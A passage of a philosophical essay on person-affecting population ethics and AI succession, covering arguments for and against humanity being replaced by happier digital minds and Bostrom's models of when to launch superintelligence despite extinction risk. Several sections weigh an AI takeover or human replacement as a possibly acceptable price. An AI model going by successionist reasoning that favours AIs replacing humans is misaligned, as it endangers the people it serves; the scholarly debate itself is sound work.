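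A more general solution is to let good lives justify creating bad ones, as Thomas does in his case of mixed addition. The happy lives of 99,999 people can then make it permissible to create one miserable life, so we no longer have to choose extinction, but they can't make it obligatory to continue humanity.

This doesn't favour humanity either when the alternative is happier successors. On Thomas's narrow, hard rule, bad human lives could favour World B, but only if they outweighed the loss to present people. The gentle version involves no such loss, so any surplus of misery in the human future is enough. If the human future contained Holtug's ten million miserable people and the artificial future contained no bad lives, we ought, on this rule, to choose the digital minds.

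### What we need from people who come later

One reason to want humanity to continue fits person-affecting views as they stand, because it concerns people who are alive now. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that humanity's survival matters more to us, in one respect, than our own. He starts from how we would react if we knew that doomsday would come soon after our own natural deaths. Most of us go on caring about our work and our families even though we know we will die. Scheffler thinks that knowing everyone will soon be gone would threaten our ability to value other things far more than knowing we will die ourselves. Searching for a cure for cancer, working for social reform and keeping up a tradition would all lose most of their point.

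If Scheffler is right, people who knew they were the last humans might find much of what they do futile, and their lives would go worse, even in the gentle version of World B. On a narrow, hard view, this loss breaks the tie. If each of the eight billion lost even one unit, we ought to choose the human future, at least if no human lives in it are bad. On a soft view, the digital minds' happiness could cancel the loss. On a wide view, the loss hardly matters, because the artificial future offers a gain of over a million units for every person now alive, and none of them can lose more than 1,000.

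How strongly Scheffler's reason counts against an AI successor depends on what present people care about. An oncologist who wants her work to save lives would not be satisfied by digital successors, because they don't get cancer. A physicist might be content if digital minds finished her theory, and someone who shares Sutton's pride in the transition from replicated to designed beings might feel that nothing had been lost. So Scheffler's reason could weaken without any argument, if people came to think of AIs as their heirs.

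The reason that today's projects and traditions give us to want humanity to continue also fades with time. Frick points out that we track asteroids that might not hit the Earth for thousands of years, long after anyone could expect those projects and traditions to survive. Glover also imagines a pill meant to make people happy enough to compensate them for being the last generation, and he still thinks it would be wrong to take it.

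The philosopher Toby Handfield accepts that our strongest reasons to prolong the species are partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects any impartial reasons for prolonging it to eventually become reasons for ending it. Our descendants may then face a tragic conflict between what they owe to each other and what they owe to the world at large.

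### Cherishing humanity

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, looks for an impartial reason to want humanity to continue that doesn't rely on adding happy lives. He argues, as he first did in his dissertation, that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not only for its usefulness to anyone. He points to our language, reasoning, responsiveness to moral reasons, art, science and sense of history. We spend millions on preserving rare species and dying languages without believing that this makes anyone better off. He thinks that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last.

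James Lenman argued in 2002 that it makes no moral difference whether humanity ends sooner or later, since it must end some time. If the value of white rhinos gives us reason to want more generations of them, he reasoned, it should give us just as much reason to want more of them now, and we don't particularly want that. Frick replies that Lenman treats final value as something to maximise, when we can instead respond to valuable things by cherishing and protecting them. Someone who wants Aboriginal culture to survive needn't want it to have as many members as possible, and nobody regrets that no humans lived alongside the dinosaurs.

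The argument is therefore compatible with the procreation asymmetry, since we can have a reason to keep humanity going even if the fact that a particular person would be happy gives us no reason to create her.

Frick's view also seems to count against replacing humanity. He quotes G. A. Cohen's observation that nobody can sincerely decide to "cherish this until something better comes along." You can value a kettle that way, but if you cherish humanity, the arrival of happier or cleverer beings is no reason to let it go. Frick allows that the reason to preserve humanity would give way if future conditions were so bleak that people's lives were not worth living, but he doesn't say it would give way because somebody else's life would be better.

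Frick's argument gives no reason to keep the population large, so a few thousand humans on a reserve might be enough to satisfy it if their culture and relationships survived. Shiller's token human communities would come close. Someone who also accepts Frick's Selection Requirement, that we should create the happier of two possible people, might even think it best to preserve humanity this way and make nearly all new people digital.

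The other way around Frick's argument is to dispute what "humanity" means. Frick himself thinks that biological survival isn't sufficient. He imagines that each generation of humans lays eggs and vanishes before they hatch, so that no generation knows anything of the last. The species survives, but the ties between parents and children, the traditions and the sense of history are gone. The paper *Humanity* suggests that most people, when pressed, seem to think of humanity as something like a corporate body, independent of its members, rather than simply as all living humans. A successionist could then argue that digital minds who grew up among us, and kept our languages and our history, would be humanity's next members. Frick's argument excludes such minds much less clearly than it excludes digital minds with no connection to us.

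### Priority for the worse-off group

Hong wants a reason based only on welfare. His theory, group prioritarianism, gives extra weight to benefits that go to worse-off groups. We add up the welfare within each group, apply a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root, and then add the results. Once digital minds as a group have an enormous amount of welfare, adding one happy human can improve the world more than adding ten super-beneficiaries.

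His example assumes that the minds are 1,000 times as efficient as humans at turning resources into welfare. If humans get *x*% of resources and the minds get *y*%, the best division maximises √(1000*y*) + √*x*, where *x* and *y* add up to 100. The sum is greatest when *y* is 1,000 times *x*, so humans should get about 0.1% of resources and the minds 99.9%. The scores for various divisions are as follows.

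| Share to humans | Share to digital minds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 230.7 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 316.4 |
| 0% | 100% | 316.2 |

If the minds were 10,000 times as efficient, the human share would be 0.01%, the figure Shulman and Bostrom guessed. Humans would get much more under a function that flattens faster. With a logarithmic function, the best division is half each, however efficient the minds are.

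With the square root, the theory opposes extinction only weakly, since keeping humans raises the score by about one part in 2,000. If keeping them also wasted another 0.1% of all resources, for instance on security, the advantage would disappear. Hong also accepts that a group's past welfare counts, so humanity might already have had some of its share.

Hong borrows from Narveson to avoid a duty to create the minds. He is in favour of making groups happy but neutral about making happy groups, so he treats populations that contain different groups as incomparable. He admits that this has an awkward result. On this principle, a ruler who split one happy population into two groups by oppressing bald people would not have made the world worse. The principle also means we can't rank World A, which contains only humans, against the gentle version of World B. The theory does oppose creating the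 minds and then letting humans die out, because a future that contained both would be better.

Someone with person-affecting views can't simply add Hong's view to what they already believe. For simplicity, Hong takes a group's welfare to be the sum of its members' welfare, so creating a happy human benefits humanity as a group, which is a reason to create her. He acknowledges a strange result. Depending on the numbers, it can be better to add one moderately happy member to a tiny aristocracy than to double the welfare of an astronomical number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

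The protection also depends on how groups are divided. Hong leaves the full account for later, but suggests that the relevant groups are those that help explain large differences in welfare. Humans and super-beneficiaries easily qualify as separate groups. The posthumans Torres describes, created by uploading or enhancing human beings, are harder to classify. If they counted as human, the whole human share could go to them, and ordinary humans could die out without any loss to the group.

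## Do these views favour building superintelligence sooner or later?

Someone who sees no reason to create happy digital minds could still have a reason to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field) sooner, because people alive today matter on every person-affecting view. Most of them will die within several decades unless medicine improves enormously. If superintelligence could cure ageing, tens of millions of them would die for each year of delay.

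Nick Bostrom raised this problem in 2003, when he estimated what we lose by delaying space colonisation. He concluded that a total utilitarian should put safety far ahead of speed, even though every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. That figure comes from his most cautious estimate, on which our supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ humans. Safety still matters more because our choices could delay colonisation only by years or decades, whereas extinction would prevent it. Since galaxies last for billions of years, cutting existential risk (the risk that we die out or permanently lose most of our potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

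A utilitarian who cares mainly about existing people has a harder choice. If none of them could live long enough to benefit from colonisation, extinction would deprive each of them of about 40 years of life. Bostrom considered that a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but wouldn't override everything else. He also thought it rash to put the chance that some of them will live long enough at less than 1%, and their gains could be astronomical. In that case, a person-affecting utilitarian must weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the danger that people alive today die of old age before they can benefit.

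### A risky operation

Bostrom (2026) builds a series of models of this trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He counts only the interests of existing people, leaving out digital minds with moral status. He thinks launching superintelligence is more like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics make, because 170,000 people already die every day.

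Let *L*₀ be the average number of years people have left without superintelligence and *L*₁ the number they would have after a successful launch. Let *p* be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching gives people (1 − *p*) × *L*₁ years on average, and never launching gives them *L*₀. So launching increases life expectancy if

*p* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁.

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). For *L*₁, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, which gives about 1,400 years (1/0.0007). The condition is then *p* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

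The arithmetic is right, and the 1,400 years needn't be exact. The death rates he cites range from 0.05% to 0.08% a year, which would give from 2,000 down to 1,250 years, and a limit from 98% down to 96.8%. The high limit depends on medicine more or less abolishing ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

The 97% figure applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. Most of the paper is about when to launch, given that safety research could make a later launch less dangerous.

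### How long to wait

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by two percentage points. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die of other causes in that year, and 80% of them would have gained from a launch, so waiting also means that about 2% of people miss that gain. These effects nearly balance, so waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk falls to about 20% (the exact figure is 19%).

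The waiting times in this table are Bostrom's. The second column follows from the formula in his appendix.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
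| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives one entry as 14.3 years when it should be 31.4. A reader who rebuilt the model pointed out the misprint on the forum LessWrong, and the formula in the paper's appendix confirms the correction.

Long waits make sense only if the risk is high and safety research makes steady but slow progress. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is almost none, waiting achieves little. Repeating the calculation every year would not lead us to postpone the launch forever, as one reader worried, because the level of risk at which we should launch stays the same while the actual risk falls towards it.

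The model's death rate is a more serious problem. The model has 2.5% of people dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths in the first year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or just under 0.8% of eight billion people. An average of 40 years remaining is reasonable, but the model spreads deaths evenly when most of them are decades away, so it exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. If we put 0.8% into the formula, with a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 11 years instead of 8 months. That overcorrects somewhat, because today's population will die faster as it ages, but it suggests that we should wait years rather than months.

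### Discounting, better lives and the worst off

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The first is a 3% yearly discount on later years of life, for people who care less about the distant future. This makes centuries of extra life much less valuable, and the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97% to about 44%. The second is that life after a successful launch might be twice as good, which favours an earlier launch. The third is that a tenth century of life may be worth less than the first. As Bostrom says, few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double the years they have left. Here is the effect of each step on how long it is best to wait when research cuts the risk by a tenth each year.

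| What the model includes | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| Also a 3% discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| Also life twice as good afterwards | No wait | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| Also diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

Making life after the launch a thousand times better rather than twice as good would change the best launch date surprisingly little, because once that life is good enough, the date depends mainly on the chance of reaching it.

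Giving priority to the worse off favours building superintelligence sooner. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many can't wait for a safer one. The exception is the view that about seventy years is a full life and that the young have a stronger claim because they may not reach it, which would justify a much longer wait. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

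### Hurry, then pause

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after the first system capable enough to launch exists, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help them. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and more slowly after that. The best pause at that stage is usually between a few months and a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning we should move quickly until we can build superintelligence and then be ready to slow down before deploying it fully.

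In one of his scenarios, the technology is ten years away, the risk is 50%, and research would cut it by 5% a year. If we could skip the ten years, the model favours doing so and then pausing for 1.3 years. At the rates he assumes, that would leave a risk of about 26%, compared with about 16% if we took the full ten years and then paused for just as long. With the model's death rate, 72% of today's people could expect to live to benefit on the fast route and 64% on the slow one. With today's actual death rate, the figures are 73% and 77%, so the slow route does better. These figures don't discount later years, and doing so would favour speed again.

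Bostrom adds that if other medical advances slowed ageing first, it would make sense to wait longer. In one case, the ordinary death rate drops to the level he expects after a successful launch, the risk starts at 80%, and the discount is only 1.5%. The best wait is then 34 years.

Bostrom doesn't present any of this as a policy. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by driving the work underground or into the military, or by becoming a permanent ban. In his replies on LessWrong, he says he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. He regards it as one possible component of a more plausible view, or as one faction in a "moral parliament", an imagined body in which moral theories share power according to how likely we think they are to be true.

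### Barnett's case for speed

Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, accepts much more of the practical conclusion. The argument he rejects comes from Bostrom (2003) and became a foundation of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Barnett thinks it works for an asteroid, which would leave nobody to colonise the galaxies, but not for AI. An AI that destroyed us would presumably build a civilisation of its own. This "catastrophe of replacement" would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but civilisation would still have a long-term future.

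If so, we have to weigh the eight billion lives that AI might take against the lives it might save. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. He says that nearly a billion people would die of disease and ageing in those ten years. Bostrom's daily figure gives about 620 million deaths, still far more than the 80 million lives that one percentage point represents. A year's delay would save as many lives as it lost if it cut the risk by about 0.8 points.

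That is a fairly low bar, and someone who expects a few years of careful work to cut the risk from 20% to 10% could accept all of Barnett's reasoning and still favour the delay. Barnett disagrees mainly because he thinks the risk is very low and that delay wouldn't reduce it much. He argues that planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through widespread use, not through pauses. In a comment on Bostrom's paper, he concedes that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

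In an earlier essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett accepted a much higher risk. He estimated that if we care about present people, delay is probably harmful on balance as long as the risk of extinction is below one in three. He relied on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which people whose satisfaction rises logarithmically with wealth would accept a one-in-three risk for the sake of AI-driven growth. People whose satisfaction levels off faster are much more cautious, but even they will accept large risks if AI also makes them live longer. The most important premise for Barnett, as for Bostrom, is therefore that AI will lengthen lives.

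### Asking the patient

A patient chooses whether to have an operation, and only the patient dies if it fails, whereas superintelligence could kill people who never agreed to it. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would go too far, since it would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence. He doubts they would, and expects most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000.

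Häggström also calls Bostrom's decision to consider only existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions while policymakers read them as advice. Häggström acknowledges that Bostrom hasn't joined the successionists, since Bostrom still treats human extinction as a disaster.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint, that the surgery comparison put a utilitarian planner in charge and ignored what the patient wanted. Bostrom replied that analysing the trade-offs can inform a patient's choice without taking it away. He added that the processes that decide the outcome will probably not be very legitimate anyway, so it is useful to know which way to nudge them.

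This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't address the demand for consent. Even if a launch would be good for people on average, that doesn't entitle a company to impose it on them. Rights can be added to a person-affecting view, as in the case of World B, and a right not to be exposed to a large risk of death without consent would rule out most of the launches in Bostrom's tables.

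### Killing 97% for certain

Bostrom says in a footnote that we can also read *p* as the share of the population that dies at launch. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that this reading has a monstrous implication. The formula would favour killing 97% of people today so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years each, because average life expectancy would be 42 years instead of 40.

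Bostrom replies that the simple model shows only that life expectancy rises, not that the risk is acceptable. His later models account for the diminishing value of extra years. He says it may matter morally that a lottery means going out and killing people, whereas a launch means allowing technological progress to continue. A lottery would also leave people with extremely unequal lives.

The commenter had anticipated part of this. If we care even slightly about future generations, killing 97% of people is better than taking a 97% risk of killing everyone, because the survivors could have descendants. So anyone horrified by the lottery should be even more horrified by the launch. This is persuasive up to a point, but someone who objects to the lottery only because it involves deliberate killing could consistently accept the launch. Still, if the developers expected the launch to kill everyone,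 "allowing progress to continue" would be a strange description of what they were doing.

### Children, and the world going on

Kulveit's other complaint is that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom had considered the first of these and expects opposing preferences to roughly cancel out, since grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may prefer an earlier one for their parents' and grandparents' sake. He says the wish that the world not end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he hasn't written.

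Another reader rebuilt the model and showed that setting that wish aside makes a large difference. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, a person who cares only about her own lifespan waits 8 months and can expect about 1,120 years of life. If people would give up 10% of that for future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect about 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. If they would give up half, they would wait at least 28 years in every case the reader tried.

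Participants in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about how much people care about human extinction. One commenter cited falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not find extinction uniquely bad. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, replied that almost any elected politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone then lived out their lives happily. Bostrom observed that governments spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on the people they now serve. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

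Habryka has the stronger argument here, because the 10% calculation needs only a modest concern for humanity's continuation, and a person-affecting view can include that concern. If living people want humanity to continue, extinction frustrates something they care about, as in Scheffler's argument about the last generation. Bostrom's model therefore leaves out some of what matters to the people whose interests it is meant to measure.

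### Would people really live longer?

The case for hurrying depends on superintelligence greatly extending many people's lives. Suppose a launch gave 1,400 years to the richest 1% and left everyone else with 40. The average would be 53.6 years and the highest acceptable risk about 25%, but the other 99% would share the danger and gain nothing.

Barnett responds to people who call radical life extension speculative by arguing that extinction is speculative too. Both depend on AI becoming extremely capable, so anyone who doubts one should also doubt the other. This is right about a superintelligence that could do either, but killing people is often easier than curing them. Bostrom himself expects that systems just short of superintelligence might spread the ability to make biological weapons long before medicine could cut death rates, because new treatments need clinical trials and years of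 distribution.

Others ask why we should need superintelligence to live longer. One critic complained that Bostrom works out what would happen if ordinary medical progress slowed ageing but never estimates how likely that is. Others suggested cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agrees that progress in either field would justify a longer wait, but he points out that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that longevity research has been slow. He also worries that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could devastate present people while they wait. He thinks the person-affecting perspective would favour much slower and more cautious AI development if we could make ourselves safe from such things.

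Bostrom's models also treat death as the worst result. One commenter feared that a small group of powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Asymmetric views give bad lives their full weight, so people who hold them should take this risk seriously. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years of life as bad as the 1,400 years after a successful launch would be good, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 49%.

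### A takeover as the price of a cure

We can restate Bostrom's gamble using World B, which narrow, hard views forbid. Suppose a successful launch would raise everyone's welfare from 1,000 to 35,000, the same 35-fold gain as going from 40 years to 1,400, and a failed launch would lead to World B, where their welfare falls to 10. On a narrow, hard view, if we add up expected welfare and no one's rights are at stake, we ought to launch as long as the chance of World B is below about 97%.

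So on such a view, an AI takeover can be a terrible wrong to the people it kills, and a very large risk of one can still be acceptable. This doesn't support successionists who want the launch for the AIs' sake, because the gamble has to be worth taking for humans who are alive now. If success would add only one year to their 40 remaining years, the highest acceptable risk would be 2.4%.

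## Why do many longtermists reject these views?

Narrow, hard views can make a 97% chance of human extinction seem worth accepting for longer lives. Many longtermists see this as a reason to doubt the views, but their main arguments use small cases about one or two possible people rather than extinction. These cases are used to show that nobody can be neutral about creating good lives without also accepting some other claim that is hard to believe.

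Longtermists have a large stake in whether these views are true. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley imagines that you have $4,500 to give away. The Against Malaria Foundation would use it to save a child, who would live another 70 years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative would use it to raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to 100 quadrillion good lives of 70 years each, the nuclear donation adds ten lives on average, or 700 years. Thornley thinks the most natural way to resist this argument for the nuclear donation is to say that the lives of people who might never exist don't count in the same way as the child's.

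The fact that priorities depend on person-affecting views is not evidence that the views are false. Someone who has spent a career trying to prevent extinction has a motive to reject them, and someone who dislikes demanding moralities has a motive to accept them, so the arguments have to be judged on their merits. Thornley calculates that expected total utilitarianism requires us all to make our lives barely worth living if doing so raises the chance of those 100 quadrillion lives by about eight in ten million. His own figures give eight in a hundred million, which makes the theory even more demanding. He also points out that you can reject person-affecting views and still refuse this sacrifice, for instance by denying that we must always do what is best.

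### A child at four or at five

John Broome's objection to the intuition of neutrality begins with a couple who could have a daughter with a welfare of 4, or the same daughter with a welfare of 5. If adding her at either level leaves the world exactly as good as it would be without her, then the two worlds that contain her are equally good. But the world where she has 5 is better, since it is better for her and worse for nobody. So adding a good life can't always leave the world exactly as good as before.

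Hong's argument about Super Siri relied on the same reasoning, and the usual response is again that the worlds with and without the daughter are incomparable. Choosing a career is a familiar example of incomparability. You might think that neither medicine nor law would be better for you, and still think so after the law firm offers another $100 a year, even though the offer makes the legal job better than it was.

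This answers the first objection, but only by making neutrality what Broome calls "greedy". *Neutrality about creating good lives* (Steele 2022) explains the problem with an example from Wlodek Rabinowicz. The first two people exist in any case, and the dash means that nobody creates the third.

| Population | Total welfare | Compared with adding nobody |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, –) | 7 | |
| (3, 4, 1) | 8 | Incomparable with (3, 4, –) |
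| (3, 3, 3) | 9 | Incomparable with (3, 3, –) |
| (3, 3, –) | 6 | |

The same three people exist in (3, 4, 1) and (3, 3, 3), and the latter is better, because it has more welfare and shares it equally. In (3, 4, –), the second person has 4 and there is no third. Neutrality implies that (3, 4, 1) is not worse than (3, 4, –), since the only difference is an extra good life. So (3, 3, 3) is not worse than (3, 4, –) either, because otherwise (3, 4, 1), which is worse than (3, 3, 3), would also be worse than (3, 4, –). Yet in moving from (3, 4, –) to (3, 3, 3), the second person loses a unit and the first gains nothing, so the extra life must have offset her loss.

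Neutrality can cancel gains too. Going from (3, 3, –) to (3, 4, 1) gives the second person an extra unit and adds someone with a good life. If that were an improvement, then (3, 3, 3), which is better than (3, 4, 1), would also be better than (3, 3, –). Neutrality rules this out, so it implies that a change can benefit one existing person, harm nobody, and create someone happy without making the world better.

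In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) applies this to climate change. Global warming will probably have a large effect on how many people ever live. If changes in population are neutral in the greedy way, he expects them to cancel out all the harm, so we would have to conclude that global warming is probably not bad. Few people who like the slogan about making people happy want that result. Steele thinks this result depends on a thoroughly person-affecting way of comparing populations of the same size, which a defender of neutrality needn't adopt.

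Greed is just as awkward for anyone who hopes to use neutrality to protect humanity. If we rank outcomes that contain the same people by total welfare, Broome's reasoning implies that World B can't be worse than a world in which present humans live out their lives and nobody follows them, because the digital minds' good lives cancel what the humans lose. To avoid this, a defender of neutrality has to allow circular rankings, like the one among Worlds A, A+ and B, or let the ranking of two outcomes depend on which other outcomes are available.

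Rabinowicz accepts much of this but keeps the intuition. In *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009), he argues that it can survive Broome's criticisms if we interpret it correctly. In *Getting Personal* (2022), he describes it as the view that there is a range of welfare levels at which adding people makes the world neither better nor worse. He acknowledges a tension, since a life within the range can be good for the person who lives it without making the world better. The range may also have an upper limit. If it does, super-beneficiaries could easily be above it, and creating them would make the world better.

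Adelstein raises a different doubt about incomparability in *It's Good To Create Happy People* (2025). In ordinary cases of incomparability, a big enough improvement to one option makes it better than the other. If the law firm offered you a pleasant job with 364 days off a year, the choice would no longer be hard. But a defender of neutrality has to say that creating Tim is incomparable with creating nobody, whether his welfare would be 10 or a trillion.

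Her answer is that Tim's case differs from the choice of a career. Both careers have merits that we can't weigh precisely, whereas someone who never exists has no welfare to weigh, however happy he would have been. This explains why improving Tim's life never settles the choice. But it makes greed harder to understand, because if there is nothing to weigh, it is mysterious how his existence can cancel a real loss to somebody else.

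Giving up the intuition, as Broome does, is also uncomfortable. According to Harvard's summary of one of his lectures, *John Broome, "Weighing Lives"*, our difficulties may then seem even worse, because a theory of value would have to take every future change in population into account.

### Two buttons and a paperclip

Adelstein's *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry* (2024) turns a similar set of comparisons into a sequence of choices. One button creates a happy person who will live to 70 and gives a 70-year-old stranger an extra year of life. After pressing it, you can press a second button, which cancels the stranger's extra year before he receives it and lets the new person live to 90 instead of 70.

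1. You should press the button that helps the stranger and creates the happy person, even if you will have the other button afterwards.
2. Once the new person is sure to exist, you should press the button that swaps the stranger's one year for her twenty.
3. If you should press two buttons one after the other, you should press a single button that has the same effects.

The single button would only create someone who lives happily to 90, leaving the stranger exactly as he was. So you should press it, and the claim that we have no reason to create happy people is false. Adelstein defends the third premise by imagining that the single button works by lowering a paperclip that presses the other two. It would be odd if each press were worthwhile but using the paperclip to press both were not.

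Pressing the buttons changes the outcome from (3, 3, –) to (3, 4, 1) and then to (3, 3, 3). Broome used the same comparisons, and Adelstein credits him with a similar argument. Adelstein is sure that helping the stranger while creating a happy person is an improvement, and infers that creating the happy person is an improvement by itself. Someone who is instead sure that creating her is neutral must infer that the first press is not an improvement.

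Adelstein makes this inference harder to accept by increasing the benefits. Suppose the first button gives an existing person 70 more years of happy life and creates someone who will be supremely happy, and the second button replaces those 70 years with an extra 300 for the newcomer. Many people would find it very hard to believe that the first button does no good. The defender could avoid this conclusion if there were a limit to how well a life can go. If no life can have a welfare above 100,000, and redirecting a benefit is justified only when the new benefit is at least four times as large, then redirecting a benefit of 50,000 to a single newcomer is never justified, because the newcomer would have to gain 200,000. Adelstein replies that this requires several other unattractive assumptions, and that the case of 70 and 300 years still looks clear.

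Another reply is to refuse the first button because we can foresee pressing the second. Gustafsson's case of Alice and Bob had the same structure, and Adelstein thinks the refusal is irrational. He imagines someone who plans to press the first button until a benefactor offers to give the baby 20 million times what the stranger would have received. She agrees the offer would be worth taking, so she decides not to have the baby. Refusing can also mean settling for less. Someone who reasons this way should prefer a button that gives an existing person and a newcomer 8 units each, with no further choice, to one that gives them 10 each and then offers the swap.

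Adelstein's principle is that if an act lets you do something else worthwhile, this counts in its favour. That isn't always true, since being able to keep a promise is no reason to make it. Frick would say the swap is similar, because it is worth making for the newcomer's sake once she is sure to exist, but before that there is nobody whose sake could count. If Aaron is right that creating people isn't like promising, the defender loses this reply, and the refusal looks as strange as Adelstein says.

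A defender could instead consider all the outcomes at once, but two of the methods from the three-way choice between humans, servants and super-beneficiaries give different results for the small numbers above. On Thomas's 2019 approach, which uses Schulze's voting method, (3, 4, 1) beats (3, 3, –) by one unit, (3, 3, 3) beats (3, 4, 1) by one unit, and (3, 3, 3) ties with (3, 3, –). So (3, 3, 3) wins and we must create the happy person, although we could have declined if (3, 4, 1) had not been available. Dasgupta's method first rules out (3, 4, 1) because it is worse than another population of the same size. The two existing people are equally well off in the remaining outcomes, so we may create the newcomer or not, as Narveson would want. Adopting a rule for cycles therefore isn't enough to save neutrality, though at least one such rule does.

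The philosopher Tomi Francis gives a version of the argument without buttons. A hundred people have a welfare of 40. We can leave things as they are, create ten billion people and give everyone a welfare of 41, or create ten billion people with a welfare of 100 and leave the original hundred at 40. The equal world seems better than the original one, since the original hundred gain and the newcomers have equally good lives. The unequal world seems better than the equal one, since a hundred people lose one unit each and ten billion gain 59 each. If both judgments are right and "better than" is transitive, the unequal world is better than the original, so adding ten billion happy people without affecting anyone else is an improvement.

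The defender can reply, as before, that the equal world stops being better than the original once the unequal world is possible, because the newcomers then have 59 units less than they could have had. Thornley doubts that this reply works here. The newcomers would be as well off as everyone else, and it is hard to see why the fact that they could have had more should lead us to create none of them and leave the original people worse off.

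### How much the sequence argument proves

Adelstein uses stronger versions of his premises to derive far more than a slight reason to have happy children. Suppose it is always worth redirecting a benefit to your own future child if the child would gain more than the other person loses, and always worth doing something that helps some people and harms nobody. Then it is worth creating anyone whose happiness outweighs her suffering, however slightly. It is also worth enduring 39 units of suffering to spare your child 40. Adelstein concludes that, together, these steps give you most reason to create a child whenever her welfare would exceed what you would lose. He adds that this needn't make it a duty.

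If this argument is sound, it supports more than the replacement argument's creation premise. It would also give existing people good reason to make large sacrifices to create super-beneficiaries, because those beings would gain far more than their creators lost. Shiller asks humans to do roughly this. But a reader could instead conclude that one of the argument's strong premises is wrong.

Adelstein acknowledges that repeating the steps would lead to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of people with wonderful lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. He is willing to accept this. He recommends that readers who won't accept it rely on the weaker premises, which still imply that we have some reason to create very happy people.

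### Amy and Bobby

Thornley also poses a dilemma for person-affecting views in general. It concerns only what we may and must do, so it doesn't assume that making the world better gives us a reason to act.

The objections start with the non-identity problem. If we must create either Amy, with a welfare of 1, or Bobby, with a welfare of 100, narrow views permit either choice, while wide views require us to create Bobby.

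To test narrow views, Thornley adds an option and calls the result Expanded Non-Identity.

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | Never exists |
| Bobby alone | Never exists | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

A narrow view could still permit us to create Amy alone. But if we created both Amy and Bobby, she would be ten times better off, he would have a good life too, and they would be equally well off. It is hard to see how we could justify creating only one of them to Amy.

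A narrow view could permit us to create both. But Bobby would then lose 90 units of welfare to give Amy a mediocre life that she would not have missed had she never existed. We could make his loss as large as we like by raising his welfare in the case where we create only him.

The last possibility is that creating Bobby alone is the only permissible choice. Then adding the option of creating both, which is itself wrong, has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before. Thornley calls this "losers can dislodge winners". A narrow version of Meacham's harm-minimising view, without his pairing of newcomers, implies this. With two options, neither choice harms anyone. With three, creating Amy alone leaves her 9 units short of her best available life, creating both leaves Bobby 90 short, and creating Bobby alone leaves nobody short.

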